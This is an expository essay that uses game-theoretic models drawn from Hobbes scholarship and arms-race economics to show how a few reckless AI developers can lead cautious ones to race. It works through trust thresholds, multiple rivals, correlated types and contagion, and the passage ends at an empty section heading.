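# Mixed player types and the effect of a few reckless AI developers

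## Moderate and reckless players, from Hobbes to AI developers

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Some of its models include more than one kind of player, with most preferring peace and a few attacking whatever the others do. Philosophers have built several such models to reconstruct an argument by Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, about why people without a government end up at war. A similar question arises for the companies and states that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI). If most developers would gladly hold back together, how much difference can one that refuses make?

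Each developer here can either *race*, which means pressing ahead without adequate precautions, or *restrain*, which means holding back to a safer pace. A company's "preferences" are shorthand for how the people who run it would rank the possible outcomes. Game theorists call a player's preferences its *type*, which rivals usually cannot see.

### Hobbes on conquerors and the modest

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes asks how people would live with no common power over them. He starts from the claim that people are equal in ability, since the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or with allies. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot share it become enemies. Anyone who sows a field or builds a house must expect others to come and take it. People therefore mistrust one another, which Hobbes calls "diffidence",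 and he says the most reasonable response is "anticipation", which means overpowering others before they can do the same.

Hobbes then adds that some people, "taking pleasure in contemplating their own power in the acts of conquest", go on conquering further than their safety requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long by defence alone, so they too must invade to build up their power. The conquerors' taste for power changes what it is wise for the others to do without changing what they want. Hobbes introduces the conquerors with the word "Also", which Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, takes as a sign that they are an additional reason for violence and not the root of it.

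Hobbes himself extended the argument from persons to states. In his account, kings have no common superior, so they keep weapons pointed at one another, forts and guns on their frontiers, and spies among their neighbours. Rivalry between states over AI fits this description fairly well. Rivalry between companies fits it less well, because companies are subject to laws and a small laboratory cannot bring down a large one as Hobbes's weakest man can kill the strongest. The argument applies to developers only in that no authority can yet make all of them, worldwide, hold back at once, and none can be certain what its rivals intend.

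### Two orders of preference

Two developers with two choices each can produce four outcomes. Seen from one developer's side, both restrain, or it races alone, or both race, or it restrains alone while the other races. A *moderate* ranks them like this, from best to worst:

both restrain > race alone > both race > restrain alone

An *unconditional racer*, or reckless developer, is one that races whatever the others do. The usual order of preference behind such conduct is:

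race alone > both restrain > both race > restrain alone

Only the top two places differ. Both kinds of developer would rather stop together than race together, and both put restraining alone last.

The Hobbes scholar Gabriella Slomp disagrees with ranking submission last. She has argued that people in Hobbes's condition would rather submit than fight, which swaps the two bottom places and turns the game into chicken. Piirimäe (2006), in *The Explanation of Conflict in Hobbes's Leviathan*, replies that whoever submits becomes a tool for someone else's ends and may have to run greater risks in the master's wars than he would have run alone. For AI developers, the corresponding dispute is whether falling behind a reckless rival is worse than racing against it. A developer that would rather fall behind is not a moderate in the sense used here, and fear of a reckless rival would push it to hold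 back rather than race.

### Three games

In the tables below, 4 is a player's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is for the developer named at the left of the row. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so 4 does not mean twice as good as 2.

Two unconditional racers play the *prisoner's dilemma*:

| Two unconditional racers | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
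| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore A's *dominant strategy*, the choice that is best whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Joint racing is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A mutual promise to restrain does not help, because each player would gain by breaking it.

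Two moderates play an *assurance game*:

| Two moderates | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now neither player has a dominant strategy. If A expects B to show restraint, A does best to do the same (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and if A expects B to race, A does best to race (2 rather than 1). Apart from an equilibrium in which both players choose at random, there are two Nash equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing. Both players prefer joint restraint, but they will keep racing if each expects the other to race.

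Eggers argues that Hobbes's moderates would race even here because, with death or subjection among the possible outcomes, they would follow the *maximin* rule, which is to pick the choice whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of racing is 2 and the worst result of restraining is 1, so a player following the rule would race. That may be right for someone in Hobbes's condition who has no idea what to expect, but it is too strong as a general rule for developers because it takes no account of probability. A developer that followed it would always race, whatever it might prefer, even if it were 99 percent sure that its rival would hold back.

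What happens when the two kinds meet? Dodds and Shoemaker (2002), in *Why We Can't All Just Get Along*, point out that Hobbes describes two personalities with different preferences, and that an encounter between them is neither of the games above. It combines the two, and they call it an *assurance dilemma*:

| Mixed pair | Racer restrains | Racer races |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate restrains** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
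| **Moderate races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing is still the racer's dominant strategy. The moderate has no dominant strategy, but it can work out that the racer will race, so its best reply is to race too and get 2 instead of 1. Joint racing is therefore the only equilibrium, which means that replacing one moderate with a racer removes the good equilibrium of the assurance game.

The racer also loses, because a moderate that knows it faces a racer will race too. The racer then gets 2, when joint restraint would have given it 3. If it could pass for a moderate, it might get 4 by racing alone.

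Not all Hobbes scholars accept the mixed game. Moehler (2009), in *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, holds that the assurance game alone best translates Hobbes's argument. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, object that his reading leaves out people who prefer conquest to peace, whom Hobbes plainly includes. They seem to be right about the text. For AI, what Hobbes meant matters less than whether every developer is in fact a moderate, which nobody can assume in advance.

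All three tables also assume that each player knows the other's type. Without that assumption, the game becomes a *Bayesian game*, in which each player knows its own preferences, has only probabilities for everyone else's, and makes the choice that does best on average given those probabilities. An equilibrium specifies what every type does, such that no type would gain by doing something else. This changes nothing for an unconditional racer, because racing is its dominant strategy against either kind of rival. But a moderate no longer knows whether it is in an assurance game, where restraint can be its best choice, or an assurance dilemma, where restraint is a mistake.

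### Why a developer might race regardless

The label "unconditional racer" describes conduct, which could have at least five different reasons: love of being first, desire for material gain, a high tolerance of risk, a low estimate of the danger, or a belief that only one's own victory would be safe.

Schaefer and Sohn supply a way to separate love of being first from plain gain. They start with material results in dollars. If both players restrain, each gets 2; if both race, each gets 1; if only one races, the racer gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Then they add what each player feels about the comparison. Write m for the player's own result, m′ for the rival's, and α for a number that they call the player's "modesty". The player's satisfaction u is:

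u = m − α · max(m − m′, 0) − |α| · max(m′ − m, 0)

The middle term applies only when the player is ahead. If α is negative, subtracting this term adds to the player's satisfaction, so the player enjoys the lead for its own sake. The last term applies only when the player is behind, and it reduces the player's satisfaction unless α is zero. When α is zero or positive, the formula simplifies to u = m − α|m − m′|. A player with a positive α therefore dislikes any gap, including one in its own favour.

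Three values of α are enough to see what follows:

| Outcome for the player | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Both restrain | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Restrain alone | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

A player with α = −1 is a *dominator*, who values being ahead for its own sake, while a player with α = 0 cares only about its own payoff. Both rank the four outcomes in the same order, and both race against everyone. Racing alone is worth 3 − 3α and joint restraint is worth 2, so a player finds joint restraint at least as good when α is 1/3 or more. Players with α below zero are dominators, those between zero and 1/3 race only for gain, and those at 1/3 or above will show restraint if they are sure enough that others will.

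So the first two motives lead to the same conduct, at least while the payoffs stay as they are. Suppose someone fines players for racing alone. A fine of 1 is enough to make the player with α = 0 indifferent between racing alone and joint restraint. The dominator with α = −1 needs a fine of 2 to become indifferent, because it would give up more than money by stopping.

The formula's moderates hold back because they dislike unequal results, even when they are ahead, which is an odd way to describe AI developers. A real developer that wanted joint restraint would more probably want it because racing is dangerous. Schaefer and Sohn note that their main result, in which a tiny share of players who race regardless can undo everyone's restraint, does not require this formula. The tables above depend only on the order of the outcomes. But α does not account for danger, which all the remaining motives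 involve.

Love of rank can also convert a player who would otherwise be a moderate. Piirimäe treats the payoffs of the assurance game (4, 3, 2 and 1) as real quantities and assumes the player cares partly about its own payoff and partly about the gap between the two players' payoffs. If w is the weight on the gap, joint restraint, which leaves no gap, is worth 4(1 − w), and racing alone is worth 3(1 − w) + 2w. Racing alone is worth more once w passes 1/3. When Piirimäe changes the payoffs to make racing alone almost as good as peace, and restraining alone much worse, a weight of just over 1/7 is enough. He concedes that any such numbers are conjecture, but the calculation makes it plausible that a fairly ordinary concern with winning, well short of a lust for conquest, could turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

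A developer may prefer to race alone because it tolerates more risk or because it thinks the danger is low. In Schaefer and Sohn's dollar figures, racing alone is worth 3 and joint restraint is worth 2. Suppose that racing alone also carries a chance d of a disaster that the developer counts as a loss of L. Racing alone is then worth 3 − dL, so the developer prefers joint restraint when dL is above 1. With a loss of 20, this happens when the chance is above 5 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 10 percent prefers joint restraint, while one that puts it at 2 percent would rather race alone. A third developer that accepts the 10 percent but counts the loss as only 8 would also rather race alone. (This assumes that all three would race against a rival that races.) The last two act alike, but the one at 2 percent disagrees with the moderate developer about the chance of disaster, while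 the other agrees about the chance and minds the disaster less.

A developer that believes only its own victory is safe sees a rival's success as the disaster and racing as a precaution. Such a developer may be entirely public-spirited. It may even prefer a race to joint restraint if it thinks it would win the race but might lose a slower contest. Two developers may both hold this belief, although at most one can be right. If both also prefer racing to joint restraint, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because neither would want an agreement to stop.

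### What evidence could change

"Unconditional" in all this means unconditional on what rivals do. It does not mean that nothing could stop the developer.

A low estimate of the danger is the motive that evidence can most easily change. A near miss, a worrying test result or a good argument could raise a developer's estimate from 2 percent to 10 percent, and in the example above that alone would make the developer a moderate.

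A developer's belief that it is uniquely safe also rests on factual claims, about itself and about everyone else, so evidence could in principle change it. Hobbes gives a reason to doubt that evidence would change it much. In *Leviathan*, he writes that people will admit that others are wittier or more learned, but hardly that many are as wise, because "they see their own wit at hand, and other men's at a distance". Similarly, a developer knows its own precautions in detail but its rivals' mostly by rumour. Inspecting a rival's work might do more to change the belief than any argument about AI in general.

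Tolerance of risk is closer to a taste. Evidence does not change it but can outweigh it. The developer that counts the disaster as a loss of 8 will prefer joint restraint once it puts the chance of disaster above 12.5 percent. A developer that races for gain will change course if racing no longer benefits it, but proof of danger to outsiders does not by itself remove the benefit. Dominators look like the hardest case, though even they must survive to enjoy their lead, and Hobbes lists fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. But Piirimäe also finds in *Leviathan* a class of "reckless glory-seekers", who care too much about honour and too little about death for this fear to restrain them much.

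### Telling fear from recklessness

The motive therefore matters to anyone who wants to change a developer's conduct. Outsiders can't reliably infer it from the conduct they see, because a moderate developer that has lost confidence in its rivals also races.

In *De Cive*, which he wrote before *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that everyone outside society has a will to hurt, though for different reasons. The man of "fiery spirit" has it out of vainglory and a false opinion of his own strength. The temperate man, who allows others as much as he claims for himself, has it because he must defend himself against the fiery one. In the preface, Hobbes answers readers who complain that he makes all men wicked. He replies that even if the wicked were fewer than the righteous, "we cannot distinguish them", so even the most honest people must suspect and anticipate others.

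An observer learns less about a developer's character from seeing it race when more moderates race out of fear. Suppose that one developer in ten is reckless and always races, and that the other nine are moderates. If moderates never raced, any developer seen racing would be reckless. If each moderate races half the time out of fear, the chance that a racing developer is reckless is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18 percent. If every moderate races, the chance is 10 percent, the same as before the observation. An outsider who sees every developer racing would therefore be wrong to infer either that the field is full of reckless developers or that it contains none.

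Public statements do not help much either. A frightened moderate will sincerely say that it would gladly stop if the others did. An unconditional racer has reason to say the same, because it most wants to race alone, which it can do only if its rivals hold back.

Restraint is better evidence of a developer's type than racing is. An unconditional racer never restrains, so a developer that has visibly held back when it could have raced is not one. But outsiders have to be able to see the restraint and distinguish it from a shortage of money, chips or staff. Also, a frightened moderate and a reckless developer behave differently only when each is confident that its rivals will hold back, which fear prevents. A developer could try to create that confidence by restraining first and watching what the other does. If the other is reckless, the first developer will have restrained alone, which is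 its worst outcome.

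## How likely a reckless rival must be before a moderate races

A moderate that restrains first is betting that its rival isn't reckless. Whether to take that bet depends on how likely the rival is to be reckless and how much the moderate stands to gain or lose. Ranks from 4 to 1 show only the order of the outcomes, so from here on the payoffs are amounts, and a one-half chance of an outcome worth 10 counts as 5.

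### One rival of unknown type

In the simplest case, a moderate faces one rival and cannot tell whether it is another moderate or an unconditional racer. Assume for now that two moderates would both restrain, so the only risk is that the rival is a racer. Let the moderate's payoffs be a if both restrain, b if it races alone, c if both race and e if it restrains alone, with a > b > c > e. Let q be the probability the moderate assigns to the rival being a racer.

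If the moderate restrains, it gets a against a fellow moderate and e against a racer. If it races, it gets b or c. On average, the two choices are worth:

restrain: (1 − q)a + qe

race: (1 − q)b + qc

Racing is therefore the better choice when:

q(c − e) > (1 − q)(a − b)

The difference c − e is the loss that racing spares the moderate if the rival turns out to be a racer. The difference a − b is what racing costs it if the rival turns out to be a moderate, since the two could have restrained together. Solving for q gives the level of suspicion above which the moderate races:

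q > (a − b) / [(a − b) + (c − e)]

With a = 10, b = 8, c = 2 and e = −6, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 8), or 20 percent. At that level, racing and restraint are both worth 6.8 on average. This moderate will therefore restrain itself only if its rival is at least 80 percent likely to do the same, and that minimum is its *trust threshold*.

If restraining alone is much worse, at −38, and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold drops to 2 / (2 + 40), or just under 5 percent. The worse it is to fall behind, the less likely a reckless rival has to be before a moderate races. This second moderate ranks the outcomes in the same order as the first and values joint restraint just as highly, but it will race against a rival that it thinks is 95 percent likely to be a moderate.

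A developer that only slightly prefers joint restraint to racing alone also has a low threshold, and will abandon restraint almost as readily as one that is terrified of being second. If e is again −6 and racing alone is worth 9.5, almost as much as joint restraint, the threshold is 0.5 / 8.5, or about 6 percent. If racing alone is worth only 4, the threshold is 6 / 14, or about 43 percent.

In the formula, q is a moderate's belief about how likely its rival is to be reckless, not the actual share of reckless developers. If the threshold is 20 percent and two moderates each put q at 25 percent, they will race each other even though neither is reckless. The race won't correct their mistake, because a developer racing out of fear looks the same from outside as a reckless one. AI developers also can't estimate q from a large population of similar cases. They know their main rivals by name, and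 each has to judge a handful of particular people.

Above the threshold, racing is best for a moderate whatever it expects other moderates to do, because too many developers would race even if every moderate restrained. The only equilibrium is for everyone to race. Below the threshold, a moderate's best choice depends on what it expects other moderates to do. At q = 10 percent, a moderate that expects the others to restrain gets 8.4 on average by restraining and 7.4 by racing, so it restrains. If it expects them all to race, it gets 2 by racing and −6 by restraining, so it races. The formula therefore gives the highest chance of a reckless rival at which moderates can still restrain, provided they trust each other.

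### Chung's model and its critics

In *Hobbes's State of Nature*, the philosopher Hun Chung (2015) uses a Bayesian game to explain why Hobbes expected a war of everyone against everyone. He argues that most earlier game-theoretic models missed what Hobbes took to be the main cause of conflict, which was uncertainty rather than selfishness. Each player is either a modest person or a dominator, whom Chung calls "vainglorious". Players can't see each other's type, and they revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Chung aims to prove that a pre-emptive attack is the dominant strategy for everyone, including modest people.

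According to Schaefer and Sohn, his proof holds if either dominators make up a substantial share of the population or people place an arbitrarily high value on their own lives.

The threshold formula helps to explain why either condition would be enough. A larger share of dominators pushes q above a given threshold. A higher value on life makes e worse, because someone who restrains alone may die, and this lowers the threshold, eventually below any given q. With a − b still at 2, a q of 1 percent leads to racing once c − e exceeds 198. If only one person in a million is a racer, c − e must exceed about 2 million. However small the share of racers, a high enough value on life makes everyone else race, though at any fixed value of life, a small enough share does not.

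Schaefer and Sohn object to both routes. They argue that a proof that needs a substantial share of dominators gives them a larger role than Hobbes does. Like Eggers, they read the conquerors as an additional cause of war, and they point out that concern for reputation drives modest people into conflict too. They grant that the share of dominators Chung needs can be fairly small, because his players value their lives highly.

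This is a fair criticism of Chung's reading of Hobbes, but it doesn't count against the mathematics. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that their own model also needs some unconditional racers. It needs far fewer, though, and none of them has to be a dominator.

Schaefer and Sohn's complaint that Chung allows only two types matters more for AI. Chung supports the division with passages from *De Cive* and *Leviathan*. Schaefer and Sohn reply that in the *Leviathan* passage Hobbes says only that some people pursue conquest further than their security requires, which is compatible with any number of types. They cite the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf for the point that people who rank the outcomes in the same order may still value them differently. The two moderates in the worked example differ in this way. At q = 10 percent, the one with e = −6 would restrain and the one with e = −38 would race.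 In a population with both, the calmer one would have to fear the nervous one as well as the racers, so a single threshold for all moderates understates the danger.

Schaefer and Sohn object to the other route, arguing that Hobbes put a limit on the value of life. Chung quotes *De Homine*, Hobbes's later book on human nature, where Hobbes calls self-preservation the greatest of goods. Hobbes writes in the same book that the pains of life can be so great that people count death among the goods. By contrast, Slomp and La Manna (1996), in *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss*, cite passages from several of Hobbes's works in which death is the worst evil, and they find the weaker view in only a few scattered places.

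Schaefer and Sohn also see a conflict with Chung's wider aim of explaining war without assuming that everyone is an egoist. They say that people who valued their own lives arbitrarily highly would refuse any altruistic act that carried even a slight risk of death. This is too strong if the value is high but finite, because they would still accept a small enough risk. It applies if Chung wants a vanishingly small share of dominators to produce universal war, since the value of life must then grow without limit. Slomp and La Manna's version is less implausible in one respect, because it treats only violent death at the hands of others as infinitely bad. Their players could still accept other risks of death, such as those of mountain climbing.

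But extreme fear of death leads everyone to attack only if the deadly outcome is being the only one to hold back. In Slomp and La Manna's version of the game of chicken, which has hidden types, the infinitely bad outcome is that both players fight. A player who sees any chance that the other will fight should therefore avoid fighting. If everyone reasons this way, nobody fights, and attacking becomes safe and attractive again. The game has no equilibrium, which they take as a reason to doubt that people in Hobbes's condition could make rational decisions at all. The counterpart for developers is a race that is as deadly for those who run it as for those who fall behind, which greatly changes their incentives.

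Chung does not seem to have answered Schaefer and Sohn directly, but his later work on John Locke still emphasizes uncertainty. In *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit*, Chung (2022) argues that self-love, moral disagreement and the lack of a common judge do not guarantee war in every plausible version of Locke's state of nature (life without government). Some failure of knowledge is also necessary, such as disagreement about probabilities or doubt about other people's moral motivation. This argument does not save either of the routes in his Hobbes paper, but it fits the role of q in the formula, because two moderates with the same payoffs will act differently if one puts q at 10 percent and the other at 30.

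It is hard to say in general how highly developers value survival. A company that expects to lose some customers to a faster rival has little reason to act as if its survival were at stake. A state that expects a hostile rival to gain a decisive military advantage is much closer to Hobbes's frightened individual, and so is a company whose leaders believe that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe for everyone. Such leaders might sincerely prefer joint restraint and still race once the chance of a reckless rival reached 1 or 2 percent.

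### Several rivals

Most developers have more than one rival. If a single racer is enough to do the harm, a moderate that restrains gets a payoff of a if every rival restrains and e if any rival races. A moderate that races gets b if every rival restrains and c otherwise. The threshold formula still holds, but q is now the chance that at least one rival is a racer.

If each of n rivals is a racer with chance q, independently of the others, the chance that none of them is a racer is (1 − q)^n. The chance of at least one is therefore:

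1 − (1 − q)^n

The table applies this to a q of 5 percent. The last column gives the highest q per rival that a moderate with a threshold of 20 percent can accept. These figures are an illustration added to the published models, not findings of Chung or of Schaefer and Sohn.

| Number of rivals | Chance of at least one racer, if q = 5% | Highest acceptable q per rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 20.0% |
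| 2 | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 2.2% |

With four rivals, the moderate restrains. A fifth raises the chance that at least one is reckless above 20 percent, so the moderate races, even though it considers no single rival more likely to be reckless than before. With ten rivals, the moderate would restrain only if it were almost 98 percent sure that each one was not reckless.

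The number of rivals matters here only because one racer does as much harm as several. If harm instead grew in proportion to the share of rivals that race, one racer among five would do a fifth of the damage that five would. That share is q on average, however many rivals there are, so the threshold for each rival would stay at 20 percent. Which assumption fits AI depends on the danger. If the first developer to build some system could shut out all the others, one racer is enough to do the full harm. If the danger is losing customers, one fast rival in a field of ten would probably take fewer of them than ten fast rivals would.

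### When rivals' types go together

Slomp and La Manna note that a player's type could in general affect its beliefs about others, but they think types in Hobbes's state of nature are more likely to be independent. Independence is harder to assume for AI developers. They hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same evidence about danger and often answer to similar investors, so whatever makes one reckless may well make others reckless too.

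For a given q per rival, this kind of correlation makes it less likely that the field contains any racer. In the extreme case, the rivals are either all racers or all moderates, and the chance of at least one racer is 5 percent whether there are five rivals or fifty. If, at the opposite extreme, recklessness in one developer somehow ruled it out in the rest, the chances would add up to 25 percent for five rivals.

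When rivals' types are partly correlated, discovering that one rival is reckless makes a moderate more suspicious of the rest. Suppose a moderate thinks there is a 10 percent chance that commercial pressure has made each of its five rivals reckless with probability one half, and that otherwise none of them is reckless. Each rival still has a 5 percent chance of being a racer, but the chance that at least one of them is a racer is 9.7 percent, compared with 22.6 percent if their types were independent, so the moderate restrains. If it then learns for certain that one rival is reckless, it must conclude that the pressure is real, and its q for each of the others rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. With independent types, its q for the others would stay at 5 percent.

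A developer can also learn from its own type. If the one-in-ten chance is an outsider's estimate for the whole field, including the developer itself, then a developer that knows it is moderate has some evidence that the pressure is absent. By the same arithmetic, it should lower that chance to about 5.3 percent and its q for each rival to about 2.6 percent. A reckless developer in the same field should expect half of its rivals to be reckless. The two would disagree about how dangerous the field is, even though each reasoned correctly from what it knew.

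### Known and suspected racers

Schaefer and Sohn compare pairs of players who can see each other's types with pairs who cannot. When types are visible, a moderate has to race only against known racers. If one player in six is an unconditional racer, both players are moderates in (5/6)², or about 69 percent, of pairs, and all of those pairs can have peace. When types are hidden, the same population in their model has no restraint, because fear spreads from one moderate to the next.

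A reckless developer gains by looking moderate only while moderates think recklessness is rare enough that they don't race. Once the probability they assign to a reckless rival passes the threshold, they race anyway.

AI developers, however, all compete at once rather than in separate pairs. If one racer is enough to harm everyone, a moderate cannot hold back with its peaceful rivals and race only against the reckless one, because its choice affects the whole field. Once moderates know that a racer is present, the chance of at least one racer is 100 percent, and they all race unless they can find a way to stop or isolate it.

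Whether knowing rivals' types helps depends on what the moderates would have done without that knowledge. In the example with five rivals, suspicion alone makes every moderate race. If types became visible, the moderates would learn in 77.4 percent of cases that no rival was a racer, and they could all hold back. With four rivals, the moderates hold back under suspicion, but proof that one rival is reckless makes them race too. Each moderate is better off with the proof, because it gets 2 instead of −6. People outside the industry may not be, because five developers now work without adequate precautions instead of one.

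## How fear of a few spreads to the rest

A calm moderate has to fear nervous moderates as well as racers. If the two groups together are large enough, the calm moderate will race too, and even calmer moderates then have to fear it. Game theorists call this spread of fear *contagion*.

### Schelling's question

The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) analysed how a small initial chance of attack might grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side came to fear what the other feared. He asked whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall victim to it. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, credit that book with the first clear statement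 of the argument.

In Schelling's formal model, either side might attack by mistake because of a false alarm, and knowing this makes the other side readier to attack. Baliga and Sjöström start instead from each side's doubt about what the other wants. They compare the result to a bank run, in which people who don't need their money withdraw it, first because a few others might need theirs, and then because everyone else is thinking the same way.

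The political scientist Robert Jervis held that such spirals happen partly because the people caught in them don't understand them. But in Baliga and Sjöström's answer to Schelling's question, the players understand the spiral perfectly and still can't get out of it.

### A game with many kinds of moderate

Baliga and Sjöström wrote their game for two countries deciding whether to buy new weapons, but it applies equally well to two developers. Each chooses once, without seeing what the other does. If both show restraint, each gets 0. Racing lowers a developer's payoff by c, which can represent money or something less tangible, such as unease about the danger. (In the last section, c was the payoff when both race.) A developer that races alone also gains μ from being ahead, and one that shows restraint while its rival races loses d.

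| Payoff to one developer | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 0 | −d |
| **It races** | μ − c | −c |

The gain μ and the loss d are the same for everyone, and d is larger. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, describe d as the motive of fear and μ as the motive of greed. Only c differs between developers, and each knows only its own. It determines which of three kinds a developer belongs to:

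- If c is below μ, the developer is an unconditional racer, because racing alone is worth more to it than joint restraint.
- If c is between μ and d, it is a moderate.
- If c is above d, it is an unconditional restrainer, because racing would cost it more than being left behind.

A moderate whose cost is just above μ gives up almost nothing by racing, so it is the type most easily frightened into racing. Moderates with higher costs are less easily frightened into it.

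Suppose that a developer expects its rival to race with probability p. With these payoffs, the threshold formula from the last section makes racing the better choice when:

c < μ + p(d − μ)

A moderate restrains only if it thinks the probability that its rival will restrain is at least the trust threshold, (d − c)/(d − μ). With μ = 0.05 and d = 1, a moderate with a cost c of 0.1 must be about 95 percent sure that its rival will restrain, while one with a cost of 0.8 need only be about 21 percent sure.

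What should the developer expect? Since low-cost types are the readiest to race, the rival will race if its cost is below some cutoff x. Write F(x) for the share of types with costs below x. The rival then races with probability F(x), so the developer's best response is to race if its own cost is below:

Γ(x) = μ + F(x)(d − μ)

Because d is larger than μ, this cutoff rises with x, so when more types of rival race, more types of developer should race in reply. Game theorists call such choices *strategic complements*.

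### The chain in numbers

In the simplest version, costs are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum c̄, so F(x) = x/c̄. Let μ = 0.05, d = 1 and c̄ = 0.9. Since c̄ is below d, there are no unconditional restrainers.

Unconditional racers are the types with costs below 0.05, which is 5.6 percent of the population. Every developer can work out that these types will race. With a 5.6 percent chance of a racing rival, racing is best for any type with a cost below 0.05 + 0.056 × 0.95, or about 0.103. That is 11.4 percent of the population, so every developer must now allow for an 11.4 percent chance that its rival races. Repeating the calculation gives the following:

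| Round of reasoning | Types that race have costs below | Share racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 5.6% |
| 2 | 0.103 | 11.4% |
| 3 | 0.158 | 17.6% |
| 4 | 0.217 | 24.1% |
| 5 | 0.279 | 31.0% |
| 8 | 0.487 | 54.1% |
| 12 | 0.822 | 91.3% |
| 13 | everyone | 100% |

Each round draws in slightly more types than the one before. The calmest moderate, with a cost of 0.9, would restrain even if its rival were only 11 percent likely to do so. By the thirteenth round, it must expect the likelihood to be below 11 percent.

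Two developers picked at random from this population are both moderates 89 percent of the time. They still race, and each gets −c instead of the 0 it would have received if both had shown restraint.

The spread of fear depends on the moderates having different costs. Suppose they all had a cost of 0.45, in the middle of the range. Each would race only if the chance of a racing rival were above 42 percent, so a 5.6 percent share of racers would not lead them to race, and they could all restrain. Baliga and Sjöström make the same point about a 1997 model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which has only two types of state, greedy and security-seeking. In that model, security-seeking states have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough.

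With a smooth spread of types, however, any share of racers above zero is enough to start a chain that reaches everyone. If μ is 0.001, only one developer in 900 is an unconditional racer, and the chain takes 45 rounds instead of 13. There is again an equilibrium in which everyone restrains only when μ is exactly 0, meaning there are no racers.

### The multiplier condition

An even spread of costs is convenient for arithmetic, but nothing guarantees it. Baliga and Sjöström therefore give a test for other distributions, which they call the *multiplier condition*. It requires that for every cost c from 0 to c̄:

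F(c)d ≥ c

If every type with a cost below c races, a developer with cost c should expect to lose F(c)d by restraining. It can avoid that loss by racing, at cost c. If the expected loss is at least c, the developer should race, since racing also gives it some chance of gaining μ. Under the condition, this holds at every point along the chain, so the chain never stops.

In the example, half of all types have costs below 0.45. If they all race, a developer with a cost of 0.45 expects to lose 0.5 by restraining, which is more than its cost of racing. Any even spread of costs passes the test as long as c̄ is below d.

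When the condition holds, everyone racing is the only equilibrium, however small μ is. This is true even if the two developers use different cutoffs. Suppose they race below x₁ and x₂, with x₁ no higher than x₂ and both below c̄. A developer exactly at its cutoff must be indifferent, so:

x₁ = μ + F(x₂)(d − μ) ≥ μ + F(x₁)(d − μ) > F(x₁)d

The first inequality holds because F(x₂) is at least as large as F(x₁), and the second because F(x₁) is below 1. But x₁ > F(x₁)d contradicts the multiplier condition, so no such pair of cutoffs exists.

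The condition can fail if nervous types are scarce. When it does, an equilibrium with some restraint exists for small enough μ, but everyone racing remains an equilibrium.

### Schaefer and Sohn's unravelling

Schaefer and Sohn get the same kind of collapse from their "modesty" parameter α, with moderates who differ in how much they dislike unequal results. If a rival restrains with probability p, the dollar payoffs and the formula for satisfaction given earlier make restraint the better choice when:

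2p − 3α(1 − p) ≥ 3(1 − α)p + (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the trust threshold of a player with modesty α:

p ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6α)

At α = 1/3 the threshold is 100 percent, and at α = 1 it is 67 percent. No player will restrain unless its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do the same, so these moderates are on the whole much more nervous than Baliga and Sjöström's.

In Schaefer and Sohn's main example, α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, and the reasoning starts by assuming that everyone restrains. The sixth of players with α below 1/3 never will, so expected restraint falls from 100 percent to 83 percent. Players with α between 1/3 and 0.5 restrain only if they expect more than 83 percent of players to do so, so they drop out as well. (Schaefer and Sohn write that players with thresholds *below* 0.83 drop out, but their own formula shows that it is those with thresholds above 0.83.) This leaves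 only players with α of at least 0.5, who are 62.5 percent of the population. Even the most modest players, with α = 1, need to expect 67 percent, so everyone races.

They also prove that even an arbitrarily small share of unconditional racers can lead everyone to race. If α is spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, there are no unconditional racers, and everyone can show restraint. If the range begins even slightly below 1/3, the only equilibrium is for everyone to race.

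A little algebra shows why. For restraint to survive among some of the players, there must be a player whose trust threshold exactly equals the share of players at least as modest as itself. When there are no racers, that share is 1.5(1 − α), and the threshold exceeds it by:

(3α − 1)² / (6α)

A square is never negative, so the threshold is too high for every player except the one at α = 1/3, where it is met exactly. Adding any racers reduces the share of players above each level of modesty, so the threshold is no longer met even there. Restraint in this population was therefore fragile even without racers, because the least modest moderates needed to be completely certain that their rivals would hold back.

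Schaefer and Sohn stress that all this happens in the players' reasoning. Nobody has to have met a racer, or even heard of one. Each developer works through the whole chain of reasoning before it acts, so they all race from the start instead of speeding up one after another in response to what they see. There is therefore no first provocation that someone could have prevented. Removing the actual racers would not help either, unless the moderates knew they were gone.

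### What the chain depends on

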